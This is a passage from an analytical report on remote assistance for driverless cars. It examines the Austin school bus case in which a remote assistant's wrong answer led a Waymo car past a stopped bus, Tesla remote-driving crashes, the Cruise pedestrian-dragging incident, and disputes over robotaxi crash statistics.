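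An average ratio doesn't show whether a company has that reserve. Suppose the illustrative fleet of 800 vehicles has one six-hour blackout a year and is otherwise undisturbed. It needs 160 assistants during the blackout and about 7 at other times. The blackout raises the yearly average only from 6.6 assistants to 6.7, so the average is nearly the same for a fleet that will come to a standstill once a year as for one that never will. Regulators would learn more from the largest number of requests a company has handled in a minute, the longest any car has waited, and the results of a drill in which many cars request help at once.

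In its filing, San Francisco wants each company to prepare an emergency plan that fits the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it and test it with them. Cummings and Koopman have both called for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's rulemaking needed to address, because the company had already identified improvements. That answer addresses power cuts better than earthquakes, which could damage roads, power lines and phone networks together.

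Companies can also shorten the queue by taking cars off the road. Seventy assistants can keep up with 350 vehicles that each need a one-minute answer after every 4 minutes of driving, so the illustrative company would have to park 450 of its 800 vehicles. It would have to start early, because a car may need to cross several dark junctions to reach a safe place to park, and each crossing can produce another request. Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles started having problems. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests began.

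## Incidents in which remote assistance failed or was never asked

A slow answer from a remote assistant mostly causes delay, but a wrong one can make a safely stopped car drive on, as happened in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. In other incidents, a remote operator drove the car into an obstacle, or the car acted on its own mistake without requesting help.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a five-lane street in Austin. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction. Investigators from the NTSB used video to reconstruct what happened next:

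1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it in the next lane.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

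The car first responded correctly, unlike the five human drivers who passed the bus. Four of them had already passed when the assistant answered, which may have made the signals seem off, but the NTSB has not explained the mistake. Its findings were still preliminary in September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027. The assistant was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against Waymo's overseas staff.

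If nobody had answered, the car would presumably have waited until the bus retracted its stop arms. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars stop for 300 buses with active signals, request help each time and follow every answer. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the cars make three illegal passes that they would have avoided by waiting.

Waymo still has a reason to involve a person. A bus parked with its signals off may not move for an hour, and a car that waited for it could block the street. But a wrong "no" can endanger a child, which is much worse than the delay from a wrong "yes", so an assistant's overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety unless the company counts the two kinds of error separately.

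Waymo's cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, according to Education Week (2026). If 300 of those weekly encounters involved active signals and a request for remote assistance, a 1% error rate would produce over a hundred illegal passes in a school year. The real number is probably much lower. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). But a citation requires a record of the pass, and Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras.

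An earlier incident in San Francisco may have had a similar cause. Waymo's federal report from January 2024, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, describes a car that stopped at a junction and then started forward on a red light. A moped rider lost control, fell and slid in front of the car without touching it. Brad Templeton's blog, Brad Ideas, attributes a serious Waymo incident, probably this one, to a remote assistance operator's mistake. If it was this one, Waymo's cars have at least twice left a safe stop after a person gave them bad guidance.

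### Can the vehicle reject bad advice?

Companies say their vehicles can reject unsafe advice, but the car in Austin had requested remote assistance because its software could not determine whether the bus's signals were active.

Some illustrative figures show why the car's own judgement offers little protection in such a case. Suppose the software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and assistants are right 99% of the time. The odds that the signals are active are then 9 to 1. A "No" is 99 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are on, so by Bayes' rule:

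odds of active signals after a "No" = 9 × (0.01/0.99) = 0.09

That is a probability of about 8%, so software that acts on the more likely state will now drive past the bus. It would have overruled the assistant only if it had been more than 99% sure before it asked.

A more cautious rule would consider how serious each mistake is. If an illegal pass is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a little longer, the car should move only when the probability of active signals is below about 0.1%. At 8%, it should wait and ask a second assistant. Another "No" would reduce the probability to 0.09%, just low enough to proceed.

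This assumes that the assistants make their mistakes independently. If both watch the same video, with glare on the bus's lights, they may well make the same mistake. The second assistant would be more useful with a different camera angle or footage from a few seconds later. Second opinions would also lengthen the queue when assistants are busy.

Waymo makes a different argument for its cars' safety in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers a software fault that made cars pass school buses. Waymo says the cars could still use their sensors to detect and avoid people while passing. This is a real but limited safeguard, because a child who steps out from in front of a bus may come into view too late for any car to stop, which is one reason the law requires drivers to wait.

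### Remote driving crashes

Tesla's remote staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, and some of them have crashed. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three cases from Tesla's federal reports:

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
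| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

In both Austin crashes, a safety monitor in the car had requested remote assistance, but the monitor's presence did not prevent the collision. The Houston operator was trying to get the car out of a dead-end road. Someone in the car might also have missed a hidden stump, but a fence and a barricade are easier to see.

All three crashes happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving. The limit reduces the damage but evidently does not prevent a collision. If the cars that hit the fence and the barricade could still brake by themselves under remote control, their braking did not prevent those crashes either.

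By late November 2026, Motorhead had counted five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In four of them, the operator took over after the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. These five were about 12% of the 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla had reported since July 2025. If remote operators drove 1% of the miles (an illustrative figure), they crashed about 13 times as often per mile as the cars did without them.

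Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take over, so the share of takeovers that end in a crash is unknown. Even if the share is high, that would be partly because operators take over in places the software has already failed to handle. Not taking over may also be worse, since hitting a stump at 2 mph does less harm than leaving a car across a fast lane until a tow truck arrives.

In more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Motorhead found no description of a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. This supports the companies' statements that their remote staff don't drive, but it doesn't rule out that advice from those staff has contributed to a crash.

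Federal records make such cases hard to find. Tesla's report on the January barricade crash, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, lists the driver or operator as "None", although its narrative describes a teleoperator taking control. According to Motorhead, Tesla left remote operators out of that field in two of the five reports, so a search by operator type would have missed those cases. Until May 2026, Tesla also redacted the narratives that revealed them.

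Wrong advice from a remote assistant is even harder to trace. NHTSA (2026) analysed 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025, and recorded whether a safety driver was aboard and whether the automation was on. These two categories don't distinguish a driverless car that crashed while following a remote assistant's suggestion from one that crashed without any advice, because the automation is on in both cases.

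### School buses the cars passed on their own

Waymo traced a group of school bus violations from before the Austin case to its software rather than to remote staff. Federal interest began with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped for the bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off.

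According to Waymo's recall report, a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, cars waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this fault and no collisions. It updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

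These were silent failures, because the software treated driving on as the correct response. Waymo's explanation does not involve remote assistants.

The update did not end the violations. The Austin school district had documented 19 by late November, according to an NHTSA official's email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Education Week reported a total of 23 by late January, including the case with the wrong answer. The NTSB later added a further case, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

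On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA has not published the total. If the total includes all 12 citations from before the fix, at least 13 incidents came after it.

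The fix could still have had an effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the fix includes roughly nine months of school. With 12 incidents in the first period and 13 in the second, the monthly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. The rate per mile would have fallen by more, because Waymo's weekly mileage doubled from about 2 million to 4 million. But the later incidents show that at least one cause remained.

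NHTSA has not yet determined that cause, which could be another software fault, wrong answers from remote assistants or both. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria that allow a car or an assistant to decide to proceed. The agency also requested video of any remote involvement in the incidents. That evidence could distinguish wrong answers from cases in which the car sent no request.

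Koopman suggested other ways to protect children while Waymo looked for a lasting fix, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the buses' online tracking data to keep the cars away from them. Either measure would make safety depend less on a car detecting its own uncertainty. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school, but the company refused.

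### Moving after a collision

A confident error caused far more harm in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph and injuring her severely.

Exponent, the engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were still visible to one of the car's cameras. Leaving the traffic lane would have been a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition after a minor side impact, but in this case the only safe response was to stay still.

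The car started to pull over without waiting for a person's approval. At a steady 7 mph it would cover 20 feet in two seconds, and even with time to accelerate, the manoeuvre can have taken only a few seconds. In that time, a remote assistant would have had to connect, notice the legs in the video and stop the car, which would have been unrealistic even with more staff or a faster connection.

Remote staff could have helped if Cruise had programmed the car to stay put until someone had checked around and beneath it. The company later recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to such a collision. A car that waits after every slight bump may block traffic, but waiting gives a person time to find what the software has missed.

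On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from between queueing cars near her school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the car's speed as 17 mph. The car braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries. She appeared too suddenly for a remote assistant to have advised the car.

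The car stopped in its lane almost at once, and the girl walked to the kerb. An assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions for moving to the side of the road. The account is still preliminary and does not establish whether the car would have waited if nobody had responded. But helping after the collision is a more suitable task for a remote assistant than preventing it, because the car had already stopped and there was time to look.

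### What Waymo's crash record can show

These incidents are a small part of Waymo's driving, and a few bad answers from remote assistance do not outweigh the overall reduction in injury crashes. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

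Others dispute how safe the cars are. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, summarises a Hunter College analysis that put Waymo's rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries at 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the rate was more than three times as high. The two comparisons use different groups of drivers and different degrees of injury, so both could be correct. New York's often slow traffic tends to make crashes less severe, and serious crashes are so rare that a few cases can change the rate considerably.

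There is a similar dispute about school buses. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer says he is confident that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Koopman's rough estimate is that the cars break the law there perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo bases its argument partly on the absence of collisions, while Koopman counts violations. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered, which would show how often the cars commit violations.

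Even an undisputed crash rate would not show whether remote assistance makes the cars safer. As with safety drivers, the rate measures the software and the people together, and there is no matching fleet that drives without help. Suppose Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100, a reduction of 82%. An outsider could not tell from that figure whether assistants had caused crashes or prevented them. Without assistants, the reduction would have been 84% if their bad advice had caused a tenth of the 18 crashes, or 78% if they had instead prevented four others.

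The crash record also leaves out most of the harm that wrong answers from remote assistants do. Illegally passing a school bus or blocking an ambulance doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits something. The individual incidents, on the other hand, overrepresent failures because they come to light when something goes wrong. Nobody outside the company knows how many times an assistant correctly told a Waymo car to wait for a school bus that it would otherwise have passed.

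Companies could measure how often remote assistants correct a car and how often they introduce a mistake by recording what each car planned to do before it received an answer. Motional's cars already send a proposed plan with each request. Reviewers could then compare the plan, the answer and the later video. For the Austin bus, they would record a mistake by the assistant, even though it didn't lead to a crash.
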